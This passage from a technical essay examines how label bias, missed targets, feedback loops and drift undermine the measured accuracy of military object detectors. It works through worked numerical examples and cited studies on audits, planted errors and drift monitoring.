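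Blind labels can also help correct the others. Penquitt and colleagues collected a small set of answers without proposals, measured how far the proposals had shifted the rest, and adjusted for it, which removed up to about half of the bias. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) describes a similar correction, along with a way to simulate how people tend to accept proposals, which can be done before paying for a large labeling effort. Both corrections adjust an object's class probabilities, so they work best when several people have judged the object, and they can't identify which of two accepted tanks is the decoy.

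Blind labeling doesn't help if the object also deceives people. The unaided experts still marked 14–26% of the fake cells. A good inflatable tank may look like a tank to every analyst who sees the frame. Only another sensor or a later view can then correct the label.

### Second reviewers and planted errors

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers see the same box. Suppose each catches 40% of the errors. If they work independently, 36% of the errors get past both, and the second reviewer reduces the share of wrong labels from 13% to 8%. But if the second reviewer catches a tenth of what the first one missed, the share falls only to 12%.

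Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators who have all seen the same suggestion can overstate the quality of their labels. Using more annotators doesn't solve this alone. In the study by Penquitt and colleagues, at least 11 people judged each object, and the proposals still shifted the result.

Majority voting can accept more fakes than a single reviewer would. If three reviewers each catch 23% of the fakes, as the pathology experts did, and err independently, a majority will accept a fake 87% of the time, compared with 77% for one reviewer. If a single objection were enough to send a box to a senior analyst, only 46% of fakes would go unchallenged. The analyst would also have to review more mistaken objections, so this rule makes most sense for classes where confusion is likely and harmful.

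Programmes can also make it easier to reject a suggestion. Participants in the emissions experiment marked fewer suggestions wrong when they had to supply the right value. They missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. For training data, letting a reviewer click "wrong" without naming the object still seems sensible, as long as an annotator checks the rejected boxes later. Paying a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so programmes may want to consider this when choosing reviewers.

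Highlighting doubtful boxes is less promising for this problem. Without highlighting, reviewers in the driving trial were least likely to edit the boxes with the most uncertain edges. Colouring those edges red reversed the pattern, improved the average overlap by 0.7 percentage points and saved about two seconds an image. But it also made reviewers less likely to edit boxes that the software showed as certain. If a programme used the same colours for class confidence, a decoy marked "tank" at 0.97 would get a blue outline, which could discourage reviewers from correcting it.

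A programme can measure c instead of guessing it by adding known mistakes to stored footage and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 100, c is probably between 30% and 50%. With f at 20%, that means between 11% and 15% of the accepted labels are wrong. This test doesn't correct any labels, but it is precise enough to show whether a programme has a serious problem.

Planted errors have to resemble the detector's own. For the same detector, the catch rates of 82% and 31% in the emissions experiment would lead to estimates that 4% and 15% of labels are wrong. A programme that planted only obvious errors, such as a box marked "tank" on an empty road, could easily conclude that its reviewers were doing well. Planting errors also may not make reviewers more careful. Participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start caught no more errors later than those who saw three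 right ones.

Staff must keep planted errors off live screens, where someone might act on a false target. They must also remove these errors before training, because reviewers will accept some of them as correct.

If c is low, engineers can stop training on accepted boxes for the affected classes. In both hospital simulations, the best remedy tested was to discard every new example that the model had already marked positive. For a detector, that would mean training on blind labels and corrections, and treating accepted boxes as ignore regions. In the example with 920 accepted boxes, this would remove 120 wrong labels but also 800 correct ones. That may be worthwhile for ordinary tanks if the archive already has thousands of them, but not for a vehicle that the detector has only just learned to recognize.

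## How missed targets stay out of the training data

A reviewer can reject a decoy marked "tank" by clicking on its box, but a tank that the detector misses has no box to click on. Unless someone happens to spot the tank and adds a box, nobody corrects the mistake, and the review log has no record of it.

Reviewed detections can therefore measure precision but not recall. Here is an illustrative comparison of two versions on footage that shows 100 tanks:

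| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks found | 60 | 40 |
| False alarms | 20 | 5 |
| Precision | 75% | 89% |
| Correction rate | 25% | 11% |
| Recall | 60% | 40% |

Precision and the correction rate both improved, but recall fell by a third. Reviewers could calculate the first two from their own clicks, but not recall. Operators would probably prefer the new version, because it raises a quarter as many false alarms as the old one.

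Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, studied the same problem in settings such as bank lending, where a bank learns whether someone would repay a loan only if it lends them the money. Suppose the bank's model judges a small group of applicants from a few early loans. If its estimate is too favourable, the bank lends more, sees defaults and corrects it, but if the estimate is too harsh, the bank stops lending to the group and gets no later loans that could reveal the error. They proved that such a model may never reach the right answer, however long it keeps retraining on the loans it approves.

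The detector could keep missing tanks under nets in the same way. If it scores them at 0.45 and the software hides everything below 0.5, reviewers never see them. If it had scored them at 0.55, reviewers would have confirmed them, and the next version might have scored them higher. However, the proof assumes that the neglected group has nothing in common with the others. A netted tank still looks a little like a bare one, so labels for bare tanks may help the detector recognize netted ones.

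Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to add a margin to each estimate, with a larger margin where the model has seen few similar cases. For a detector, this would mean showing annotators some boxes that score below the threshold, especially for rare types of target. It wouldn't help if the detector draws no box around a tank at any score.

### How a missed target becomes background

Because training usually treats unboxed areas as background, a missed tank in a training frame becomes an example of empty ground.

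In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018), Wu, Bodla and colleagues measured how much missing labels harm a detector by deleting labels at random from a set of everyday photographs. They trained a standard detector in two ways, either counting the objects that had lost their labels as background or leaving those areas out of training. The scores are mean average precision out of 100.

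| Labels deleted | Counted as background | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| 30% | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| 40% | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| 50% | 69.1 | 74.5 |

With 30% of the labels missing, the score fell by only 4.5 points. Slightly more than half of that drop came from counting real objects as background, and the rest came from having fewer examples.

But average precision depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, not on the scores themselves. Wu and colleagues found that the detector still ranked unlabeled objects above empty areas but gave real objects lower scores than before. A unit that kept its threshold at 0.5 would therefore miss more targets than the table suggests. They recommend resetting the threshold for each class, which requires some fully labeled images.

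Missing labels appear to do little harm to detectors trained on aerial images. In *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024), a detector's score fell by less than two points as the share of missing labels rose to 60%. Badly placed boxes did far more harm, cutting the score nearly in half at a noise level of 30%.

A fielded detector tends to miss small, faint and hidden targets rather than a random selection. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label* (2025) compared random and size-biased label loss by removing 30% of the labels from a set of pedestrian images. The detector's miss rate was 13.0% after random removal and 13.9% when small boxes were more likely to be removed. That difference is modest, but many small pedestrians kept their labels. If a detector misses every tank under a net, the training data may contain no labeled netted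 tanks to offset the unlabeled ones. I expect the damage to be much worse in that case, though these experiments don't test it.

When no one reviews the labels a detector learns from, its misses can build up. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Domain Object Detection via Multi-Granularity Confidence Alignment based Mean Teacher*, adapted detectors to new conditions such as fog by training them on labels produced by a copy of the detector. The copy gave faint and tiny objects low scores or missed them, and with one common type of detector, the standard method reduced accuracy as training went on. Kim and Moghimi (2026), in *Multimodal Urban Tree Detection from Satellite and Street-Level Imagery*, saw a similar decline when a tree detector learned from its own labels. When people labeled its uncertain or incorrect predictions instead, it made fewer false alarms and missed fewer trees.

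Ignore regions can limit the damage from missed targets. *An Iterative Labeling Method for Annotating Fisheries Imagery* (2022) applies them to unlabeled areas that the detector scores above a set threshold, and uses reviewer-rejected boxes as background examples. This is a sensible default, but training still treats an unlabeled object scored near zero as background.

Missing labels can also make the reference test set misleading. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators search four well-known image sets again. Experts then checked 600 random images from each of three sets and all 500 validation images from the fourth, Cityscapes. The share of objects missing from the original labels ranged from 11% in Cityscapes to 42% in KITTI. The KITTI figure is high partly because KITTI's annotators had deliberately left some regions unlabeled. A detector trained on the original KITTI labels scored 78.5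 when tested on those labels, and a general-purpose detector scored 29.2. On the fuller labels, their ranking reversed, with scores of 27.3 and 39.4. Rankings were mostly stable on the other sets. A military test set built from reviewed detections could have the same problem as KITTI, because any tank that the old version missed and a new version found would count as a false alarm.

### When detections steer the sensors

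In the cases so far, the missed tank is still in the footage, but detections often also determine where a sensor is pointed next. Kim and Moghimi used satellite images of Los Angeles to locate trees, then fetched street-level photographs only of the places where the satellite detector had found one. This saves much searching, but a tree the satellite detector missed is not checked again from the street. A headquarters that sends its drones wherever a detector has marked vehicles in satellite images also saves searching, but its drones are not sent to check for vehicles the detector missed.

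Ensign and colleagues (2018) analysed this kind of loop for predictive policing, where software sends patrols to areas with many recorded crimes. They used an urn model, a standard device in probability. A version with drones works like this:

1. Put ten balls marked "north" and ten marked "south" in an urn.
2. Each day, draw a ball, send the drone to that area and put the ball back.
3. If the drone finds a target, add another ball for the same area.

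Suppose a flight finds a target 40% of the time in the north and 20% of the time in the south. The urn would typically develop roughly as follows:

| Flights so far | Balls for north | Balls for south | Chance that the next flight goes north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 300 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 2,900 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,900 | 4,000 | 200 | 95% |

The north is twice as productive, but its share of flights keeps rising past two-thirds towards 100%, because it gets both more finds per flight and more flights. Even if the two areas were equally productive, early luck could decide the split. If each area started with one ball, there would be a one-in-five chance that one of them ended up with more than 90% of the flights.

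The correction is to draw a second ball after each find and add a new one only if the second ball is for the other area. At 75% north, 100 flights produce about 30 finds in the north and five in the south. A quarter of the northern finds add a ball, for a total of 7.5, and three-quarters of the southern finds do, for a total of 3.75. This is the correct ratio of two to one, and it holds for any split, so the urn settles at two-thirds north. In practice, a headquarters could get much the same result by counting finds per flight instead of total finds.

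This correction accounts for where the drone has flown, but not for the vehicles the detector misses. Suppose half of all flights in either area pass over a vehicle, and the detector's recall is 80% on the open ground in the north and 40% in the southern forest. The detector would again find a vehicle on 40% of northern flights and 20% of southern ones. The corrected urn would then send two-thirds of the flights north, although both areas hold the same number of vehicles.

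Some of the model's assumptions fit military surveillance well. Drones are scarce, they record only what they fly over, and a commander under pressure has good reason to send them back to an area where they found targets last week.

Other assumptions of the urn model fit less well. The basic version includes no outside information, whereas an army also gets troop reports, radio intercepts and satellite images. Ensign and colleagues found that adding crimes reported by residents weakens the runaway effect but doesn't remove it. Complete coverage would remove it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the observation that this kind of prediction works for earthquakes because seismographs are everywhere and record each one regardless of the forecast. Satellites that photograph a whole front come closer to that coverage than patrol cars do, provided the detector can find the targets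 in their images.

Targets also move. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on real crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios, but not when a change in crime patterns drew police to other neighbourhoods. Enemy positions may change much faster than crime patterns, and an enemy has an incentive to move wherever the drones aren't.

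The urn model also assumes that the goal is proportional coverage, which an army may not want. If the only aim is to find as many targets as possible and nothing ever changes, sending every flight north is correct. But the training data then gains almost no new images of the southern forest, so the detector's recall there stays at 40% and the south continues to look unproductive.

### Outcomes known only where someone acted

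Statisticians call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Training on released defendants gives a model no direct information about the kinds of people whom judges always detain, and its accuracy on released defendants may not hold for everyone else. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data come from the decision system that the evaluators want to improve.

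Strike video omits missed targets because it shows only targets that someone attacked. A programme that measured its detector against confirmed strikes could report excellent recall, because the comparison would leave out vehicles that nobody noticed.

If drones film the forest a tenth as often as the open ground, engineers can compensate by giving each forest image ten times the weight, but they can't make this statistical adjustment if they have no labeled forest images. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. They propose filling some of the gaps with the experts' own decisions where those experts consistently agree. That would be risky for empty-looking frames,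 since analysts may agree that a frame is empty because they all overlooked the same tank.

When a detector misses a tank, an annotator can still look for it in the stored frame, whereas in bail decisions nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

### Estimating what nobody found

The most direct method is an audit sample, which consists of images drawn at random and labeled without sight of the detector's output. Suppose annotators search 300 random frames completely and find no target that the detector missed. If a share p of all frames contained a missed target, the chance of drawing 300 frames without one would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

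(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

At 95% confidence, at most about 1% of frames contain a missed target, but that could still be 10,000 frames in a million. If the detector correctly finds targets in only 1% of frames, the audit can't rule out that it misses about as many as it finds, a recall of around 50%.

The calculation also assumes that the frames are independent and that the annotators find every target. If they find only 70% of the targets that the detector missed, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%. Annotators normally overlook some objects. Even the fuller labels that Penquitt and colleagues produced by having several people search each image in turn missed between 4% and 12% of objects.

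Programmes can find more missed targets for the same work by searching the likely frames first, but they still need to search some of the unlikely ones. Suppose 100,000 frames show no boxes, and 5,000 of these have a weak detection below the display threshold. Annotators search 200 of the 5,000 and find missed targets in ten, which suggests about 250 such frames in that group. They also search 200 of the 95,000 frames with no weak detection and find no missed targets. Up to 1.5% of the 95,000, or about 1,400 frames, could still contain them, so most of the uncertainty is in this group.

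Software that looks for missing labels has the same weakness if it relies on another detector. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, tested several such tools on pedestrians in KITTI. With the smallest pedestrians excluded, 330 labels were missing or badly placed. One detector's boxes covered 186 of them and another's covered 260. With small pedestrians included, the tools missed up to 66% of the errors. These tools can find some missing labels with little effort, but they can't show that few remain.

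Another method uses two reviewers who search the same frames independently. Suppose one finds 40 targets and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If that is also the second reviewer's success rate on targets in general, the 30 finds are 60% of the total:

Estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the reviewers found 46 different targets, so about four remain unfound. A detector can replace one of the reviewers. If a person finds 40 targets without seeing the detector's boxes, and the detector marks 24 of those 40, its estimated recall is 60%.

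The estimate comes out too low if both reviewers saw the same machine boxes. Suppose there are really 100 targets and the detector has boxed 50 of them. Each reviewer accepts all 50 and independently spots a fifth of the rest, or ten more. Each then has 60 targets. They share the 50 boxed ones and, on average, two of the others, so the estimate is:

60 × 60 ÷ 52 ≈ 69

The reviewers found 68 different targets between them, and the calculation suggests that they missed about one, but they actually missed 32. The estimate was too low because the boxes led the reviewers to find the same targets, and the formula estimates fewer misses when reviewers agree.

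Hiding the boxes doesn't completely solve this, because some tanks are hard for everyone to see. Two people working alone will still tend to find the same easy ones and miss the same hidden ones. So the result is best read as a minimum, as long as the reviewers mark vehicles correctly and can tell when two marks refer to the same one.

### What an audit costs in wartime

If searching a frame takes one minute, for example, one annotator needs five hours to search 300 frames, and two independent searches take ten hours in total. Annotators spend most of that time looking at empty fields, which is hard to justify to a headquarters with live video that nobody is watching.

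Crowded scenes take much longer. In *S²Teacher*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that fully labeling one aerial image with 411 objects took about 45 minutes with rotated boxes and about 23 minutes with points. An audit that just counts misses needs only points. Its annotators can't save time by labeling a tenth of the objects, as they might for training, because they need to find the ones that others overlooked.

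Annotators with the right clearance can search stored footage for missed targets, so the search doesn't have to happen live or near the front. In a difficult week, a unit can save the random frames and postpone the search. But it can't reconstruct the sample later if the software has kept only frames with detections.

A programme has to weigh that cost against the harm from misses that none of its numbers include. Operators may eventually learn of a missed tank when it fires, but they probably won't learn of a missed civilian. The class list can make this worse. Recall covers only the classes on the list, so if a detector has no class for ambulances, an ambulance can never count as a missed target. Its developers could report 95% recall on military vehicles even if the detector drew no box around a family standing beside one, and an operator might take the missing box as a sign that nobody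 was there.

A general audit is too small to show how often the detector finds people. If people appear in 5% of 300 random frames, only 15 frames show any. If the detector marks the people in 12 of those 15, its true success rate could be from about 52% to 96%. Civilians and protected buildings therefore need their own sample, in which annotators mark them even if the detector has no class for them.

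The most useful frames for that sample are probably those recorded just before strikes, where a miss could have led to deaths. There are far fewer of these than ordinary surveillance frames, and a force that checks its strike videos already has people looking at some of them. I think searching them should take priority over the general audit when there is time for only one. The search would still leave out anyone the camera couldn't see, such as people inside a building, so finding no missed civilians in the frames would not show that none were at the site.

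## Noticing drift when true labels are scarce

An audit describes only the weeks its frames come from. By the time annotators have searched those frames, the detector may be working over snow or with a new camera, and its recall may have changed again. Staff would soon notice the change if they learned each evening which boxes had been wrong, but in war this information arrives late or never. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives a milder example from business, in which a company predicts which customers will leave and has to wait a month or a year to find out whether they did.

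Monitoring software therefore has to infer drift from indirect evidence. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) points out that drift detectors observe only statistics derived from a model, not drift itself. Those statistics don't always track accuracy, so a drift detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real decline.

### Test sets that age

The reference test set can't reveal drift on its own, because an unchanged detector always gets the same score on the same images. If it found 80% of the tanks in the test set in March, it will find 80% of them in December, even if conditions at the front have changed.

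In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three models to classify aerial scenes from one image collection. The models scored 97–99% on held-out images from that collection, but only 84–93% on two other collections with matching classes. In the harder comparison, the three scores were within one point of each other on the held-out images but differed by up to seven points on the new ones, so the old test set was also a poor guide to which model would cope best with change. These models classified whole scenes, and the collections differed in several ways at once, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a detector.

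A test set built from accepted detections is worse, because it contains the detector's own mistakes. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes marked "tank" in footage that shows 1,250 tanks, and 800 of the boxes are correct. Reviewers accept those 800 and 120 wrong ones. If the 920 accepted boxes become the test labels, the detector finds all of them, so its measured recall is 100% and its measured precision is 92%. The true figures are 64% and 80%. If engineers refresh the test set this way every month, measured recall will stay at 100% however many tanks the detector starts to miss.

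A better approach is to add a small set of randomly chosen, blindly labeled frames each month and keep the sets separate. If both sets contain enough tanks and the same detector finds 80% of them in June but 61% in December, its accuracy has drifted. The old sets can also be used to check whether an update has caused forgetting.

New slices take time to label, so programmes also watch quicker signals:

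| Signal | New labels needed | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the images | None | A new season, region or camera | A decoy that looks like a tank |
| Changes in confidence | None | Blur or darkness that makes the detector unsure | Confident mistakes |
| Agreement between models | None, or a few | Unfamiliar objects on which the models differ | Mistakes that the models share |
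| Correction rate | Reviewers' ordinary clicks | Errors that reviewers notice | Accepted errors and missed targets |
| Accuracy on audit samples | Complete blind labels | Any error that annotators can recognize | Small or very recent changes |

### Changes in the images

Software looks for changes in the images by turning each one into an embedding and comparing the embeddings from a window of recent images with those from a reference set, collected when the detector worked well. A statistical test then estimates how likely a difference this large would be if nothing had changed.

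Almansour and Tonguz tried eight versions of this with windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally caught the change more often, but a unit has to wait longer for them to fill. One test caught it consistently with only 16 images, while another rarely did without a larger window. Their detection rate counts only windows of changed images, so it doesn't show how often each test would raise a false alarm. They also tried checks that judge one image at a time. These scored an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one in only 71–77% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

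A change in the images is also weak evidence that accuracy has fallen. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that a shift in microscope images does not reliably indicate worse performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that engineers rely on measures of shift even though these correlate only weakly with actual losses. Flying at dusk instead of noon alters nearly every pixel, but a thermal detector may work just as well.

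The opposite failure is more dangerous. If the enemy replaces half its tanks with convincing inflatable decoys, the correct labels change, but the images may look much as they did before. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, explain that methods that monitor only the inputs can't detect a change in what those inputs mean unless the inputs change too.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

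A detector outputs a confidence score with every box, without needing true labels, so it is tempting to estimate accuracy from these scores. In *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, a concept paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Moore (2023) proposes measuring a battlefield model's uncertainty and collecting new images of whatever the model becomes less certain about, such as one type of enemy tank. Moore says most such deployments don't measure uncertainty.

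Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give a simple formula for classifiers called average thresholded confidence. It has two steps:

1. On labeled images, choose a cut-off t so that the share of images scoring below t equals the model's error rate.
2. On new, unlabeled images, estimate the error rate as the share scoring below t.

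For example, 200 of a detector's 1,000 labeled boxes might be wrong. If exactly 200 of the boxes score below 0.62, t is set to 0.62. If 350 of 1,000 boxes in this month's footage score below t, the estimated error rate is 35%, which suggests that precision has fallen from 80% to 65%. The low-scoring boxes need not be the wrong ones, as long as the number of boxes below t still matches the number of wrong boxes. The method can't estimate recall, because a target without a box has no score.

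On a benchmark of satellite images, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Averaging the model's confidence scores gave an average error of 12.8 points, even after the researchers had adjusted the scores to match accuracy on familiar data. But the method did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subtypes, as would happen if a detector trained on older tanks were used on a new type of tank. In the worst of four such tests, the average error was 18 to 20 points, depending on the type of score, compared with about 10 when the subtypes were familiar.

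The estimate can also be far too high. The Air Force's target recognition model assigned about 90% confidence to answers that were mostly wrong, so with a cut-off of 0.62, this method would have estimated that the model was nearly always right.

Garg and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can work for every sort of change. Suppose two stretches of front produce identical footage, but one is full of tanks and the other is full of perfect decoys. The detector draws the same boxes with the same scores in both, so any formula based on images and scores gives the same estimate, although precision is high in the first and zero in the second. Every such method depends on an assumption about what has changed, and a programme usually can't check that assumption without labels.

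Detectors are harder to assess because their accuracy also depends on where they place boxes and which objects they miss. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) adapted several methods to vehicle detectors for street images. Average thresholded confidence was typically off by about nine points of mean average precision, a large error given that true scores on the altered images they used to fit the estimates ranged only from about 0 to 40.

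Their own method estimated a detector's score with a typical error of about five points. It uses the overlapping candidate boxes that a detector normally discards before giving its final answer. If a strong final box has many strong candidates around it, the detection is probably sound. If a weak final box closely matches its even weaker neighbours, the detector has probably marked a spot with no object. A formula fitted to labeled image sets converts these patterns into the estimated score.

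In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) estimate the recall and false alarms an operator can expect at each threshold in the current conditions. They ran a fixed person detector on photographs with 17 kinds of artificial damage, including blur, noise and fog, and trained a small second model to predict both measures from the detector's internal response to a single image. The best threshold fell from about 0.27 on clean images to 0.05 on pixelated ones.

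Letting the second model choose the threshold raised F1, a score that balances precision and recall, from 0.641 to 0.660. The best threshold for each condition would have reached only 0.662, so the model chose nearly as well as possible, but changing the threshold could do little for damaged images. The method also has to learn each kind of damage from labeled examples, which don't exist for disguises that haven't appeared yet.

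### Agreement between models

Two detectors trained separately on the same data will often make different mistakes on unfamiliar images. If they disagree on 5% of objects in June and 20% in December, at least one of them has probably become less accurate. Garg and colleagues tested a method that uses the disagreement rate as an estimate of the error rate. The estimate was off by 5.7 percentage points on the satellite images and by almost 30 on the hardest set of unfamiliar subtypes, where the two models must often have made the same mistakes.

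A programme with only one detector can compare it with a disturbed copy of itself. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) randomly switches off some of the detector's internal features and measures how far its boxes move. In the vehicle tests by Yoo and colleagues, this method had a typical error of about seven points. But a detector trained on hundreds of labels that wrongly call a decoy a tank may draw a very stable box around the decoy.

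Fresh labels can break this false agreement. Pham's team, which included staff at the telecoms company Ericsson, built a system called CDSeer that compares the fielded model with an "inspector" model:

1. The software groups the latest data into clusters and picks a few examples from each.
2. Experts label them, and the software extends the labels to similar examples nearby.
3. The inspector retrains on these labels while the fielded model stays as it is.
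4. If the two start to disagree much more often, the software issues a warning.

Because the inspector keeps learning, it can detect a change in what the labels mean even when the images look the same. If experts identify some of this month's "tanks" as inflatable, the inspector's predictions may begin to differ from the fielded model's. Pham and colleagues tested the system mainly on streams of tabular data. Their method for images compares pixels directly and requires pictures no larger than 28 by 28 pixels, so it would need considerable changes to work with drone footage.

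### A correction rate that doesn't move

Reviewers produce the correction rate as part of their normal work, and a sudden jump is worth investigating. A steady rate is much less reassuring, because it depends on both the detector's errors and the share of them that reviewers catch:

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boxes per 1,000 detections | 100 | 200 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
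| Boxes rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Correction rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong boxes accepted | 20 | 120 |

In autumn, the detector makes twice as many errors and six times as many wrong labels reach the training data, but the correction rate stays flat because reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. The numbers are illustrative, but the coincidence is plausible, since an offensive could bring unfamiliar vehicles and exhausted reviewers in the same week.

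Planted errors can separate the two causes. If reviewers rarely reject correct boxes, the detector's error rate is roughly the correction rate divided by the share of errors caught, which gives 10% in spring and 20% in autumn. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the autumn error rate could plausibly be from 16% to 27%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the detector has got worse since spring. The programme has to repeat the test, because applying the spring catch rate to autumn corrections would hide the decline.

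In *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, Garcia-Rubio and Heck calculate a "Drift Avoidance Value" for each type of target, such as tanks or humans, from the images, the detector's confidence and people's corrections. They use it to alert users and support retraining. The study has co-authors at the US Army Research Laboratory, which wants to know when drift affects its detectors.

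Combining reviewers' corrections with the detector's confidence scores makes sense because a correction to a box scored at 0.4 is unsurprising, while a run of corrections to boxes scored at 0.95 suggests that the detector's rules no longer fit the data. However, errors that reviewers accept could still distort the combined measure.

The researchers took a YOLO detector trained on thousands of images, tested it on 200 more and retrained it with users' corrections. Accuracy improved by 3%. If that means three percentage points on 200 images, the net gain was six images. For example, the new version might have fixed ten errors and introduced four, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. If the researchers measured the gain on the same 200 images they used for retraining, some of it could be due to memorization.

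A test this small can show that the parts work together, from a user's correction to a retrained model. But the accuracy gain is evidence only about retraining. To judge the warning, researchers would need to track the value over months of footage with known changes in accuracy and count the late and false warnings.

### Fresh labels and a second model

Blind labels on random frames are the most trustworthy signal, but they are imprecise in small numbers. Suppose a detector's recall used to be 80%, and it now finds 18 of the 25 targets in an audit sample, or 72%. Its true recall could be from about 52% to 86%, so it may not have changed. If it found 70 of 100 targets, the range would be about 60% to 78%, which is fairly good evidence of a decline. If one random frame in 20 shows a single target, annotators would have to search about 2,000 frames to find 100 targets, which would take about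 33 hours at a minute per frame.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a few true labels further with a second model that labels the remaining images. In its basic form, their estimate is:

Estimated error = error implied by the second model on unlabeled images + (true error − implied error, both on labeled images)

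Suppose the fielded model's error rate, measured against the second model's labels, is 10% on the unlabeled images and 12% on the labeled ones. Measured against the true labels, its error rate on the labeled images is 18%. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by six points, and adding those points to the 10% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the true labels correct for its errors.

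The software warns when there is enough evidence that the average error since release exceeds the old error by more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang and colleagues tested this on small photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one true label and 15 unlabeled images at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. Their method warned at about step 760, while a method using only true labels warned at about step 800 and one using no true labels never warned during the test. Their method therefore needed only about 40 fewer labels than true labels alone, and they had allowed a fairly high risk of a needless warning, up to 25% over the whole run.

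Averaging the error rate since release also delays warnings for a detector that has been in service a long time. If its error rate is 10% for 500 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 167 days to pass 15%. If the jump came after 50 days, it would take 17. A programme facing sudden changes of disguise would do better to average over recent weeks.

### Testing each batch before training on it

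Engineers can check for drift with little extra work each time they retrain. When a new labeled batch arrives, they can score the current detector on it before adding the batch to the training data. If they trained first, the score would partly reflect the detector's memory of that batch. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) applies this method to software that recognizes household devices from their network traffic, scoring the existing model on each new window of data before any update.

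The score depends on how the batch was selected. A batch made entirely of rejected boxes gives a precision of zero even if the detector is excellent, and a batch of uncertain frames will score lower than ordinary footage. The score on the randomly selected frames in each batch is therefore the one worth tracking over time.

Those random frames can also reveal drift that the monitor misses. The network study labeled only the data its monitor had flagged, 2.66% of the total. Accuracy improved substantially but didn't fully recover. For one smart speaker, F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.446 and then to 0.389 over three consecutive windows.

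Here is what the reported shares would mean for 3,600 frames, or ten hours of video sampled every ten seconds, if labeling took a minute per frame:

| Method | Share labeled | Frames | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' test | 6.25% | 225 | 3.8 |
| Earlier methods, on average, according to Pham and colleagues | 5% | 180 | 3 |
| Network traffic study | 2.66% | 96 | 1.6 |
| CDSeer | At most 1% | 36 | 0.6 |

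Pham and colleagues report that some earlier methods needed labels for up to 100% of the data. On Ericsson's data, CDSeer used 99% fewer labels than a leading alternative. None of these figures comes from a test on a detector, and the share of data labelled can be misleading. If one frame in 20 held a target, CDSeer's 36 frames would contain about two targets, far too few to measure recall. A programme with a thousand times as much video could label a much smaller share and learn more.

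### When to warn and when to retrain

Whatever the signal, someone has to decide how large a change should trigger a warning. Suppose annotators carefully check 100 random detections each week, and normally 10% are wrong:

| Wrong detections that trigger a warning | Needless warnings per year | Average wait if errors rise to 15% | Average wait if errors rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or more | 10 | 1.3 weeks | 1.0 week |
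| 15 or more | 4 | 1.8 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 18 or more | 0.5 | 4.2 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 20 or more | 0.1 | 9.4 weeks | 1.9 weeks |

Raising the limit from 15 to 20 nearly eliminates needless warnings and still catches a doubling of errors within about two weeks. But a smaller rise in errors would go unnoticed for more than two months, by which time the enemy may have changed its disguise again. Checking more detections each week would shorten these delays without adding needless warnings, but it would take more labor.

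The limit can change during the year. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, proved that a threshold that adapts over time can outperform any single fixed one. Their proof combines the best threshold for each stretch of data, which a programme knows only in hindsight, so they also proposed an algorithm that adjusts the threshold as data arrive. A programme could more simply lower the limit before the first snow or when a new camera enters service.

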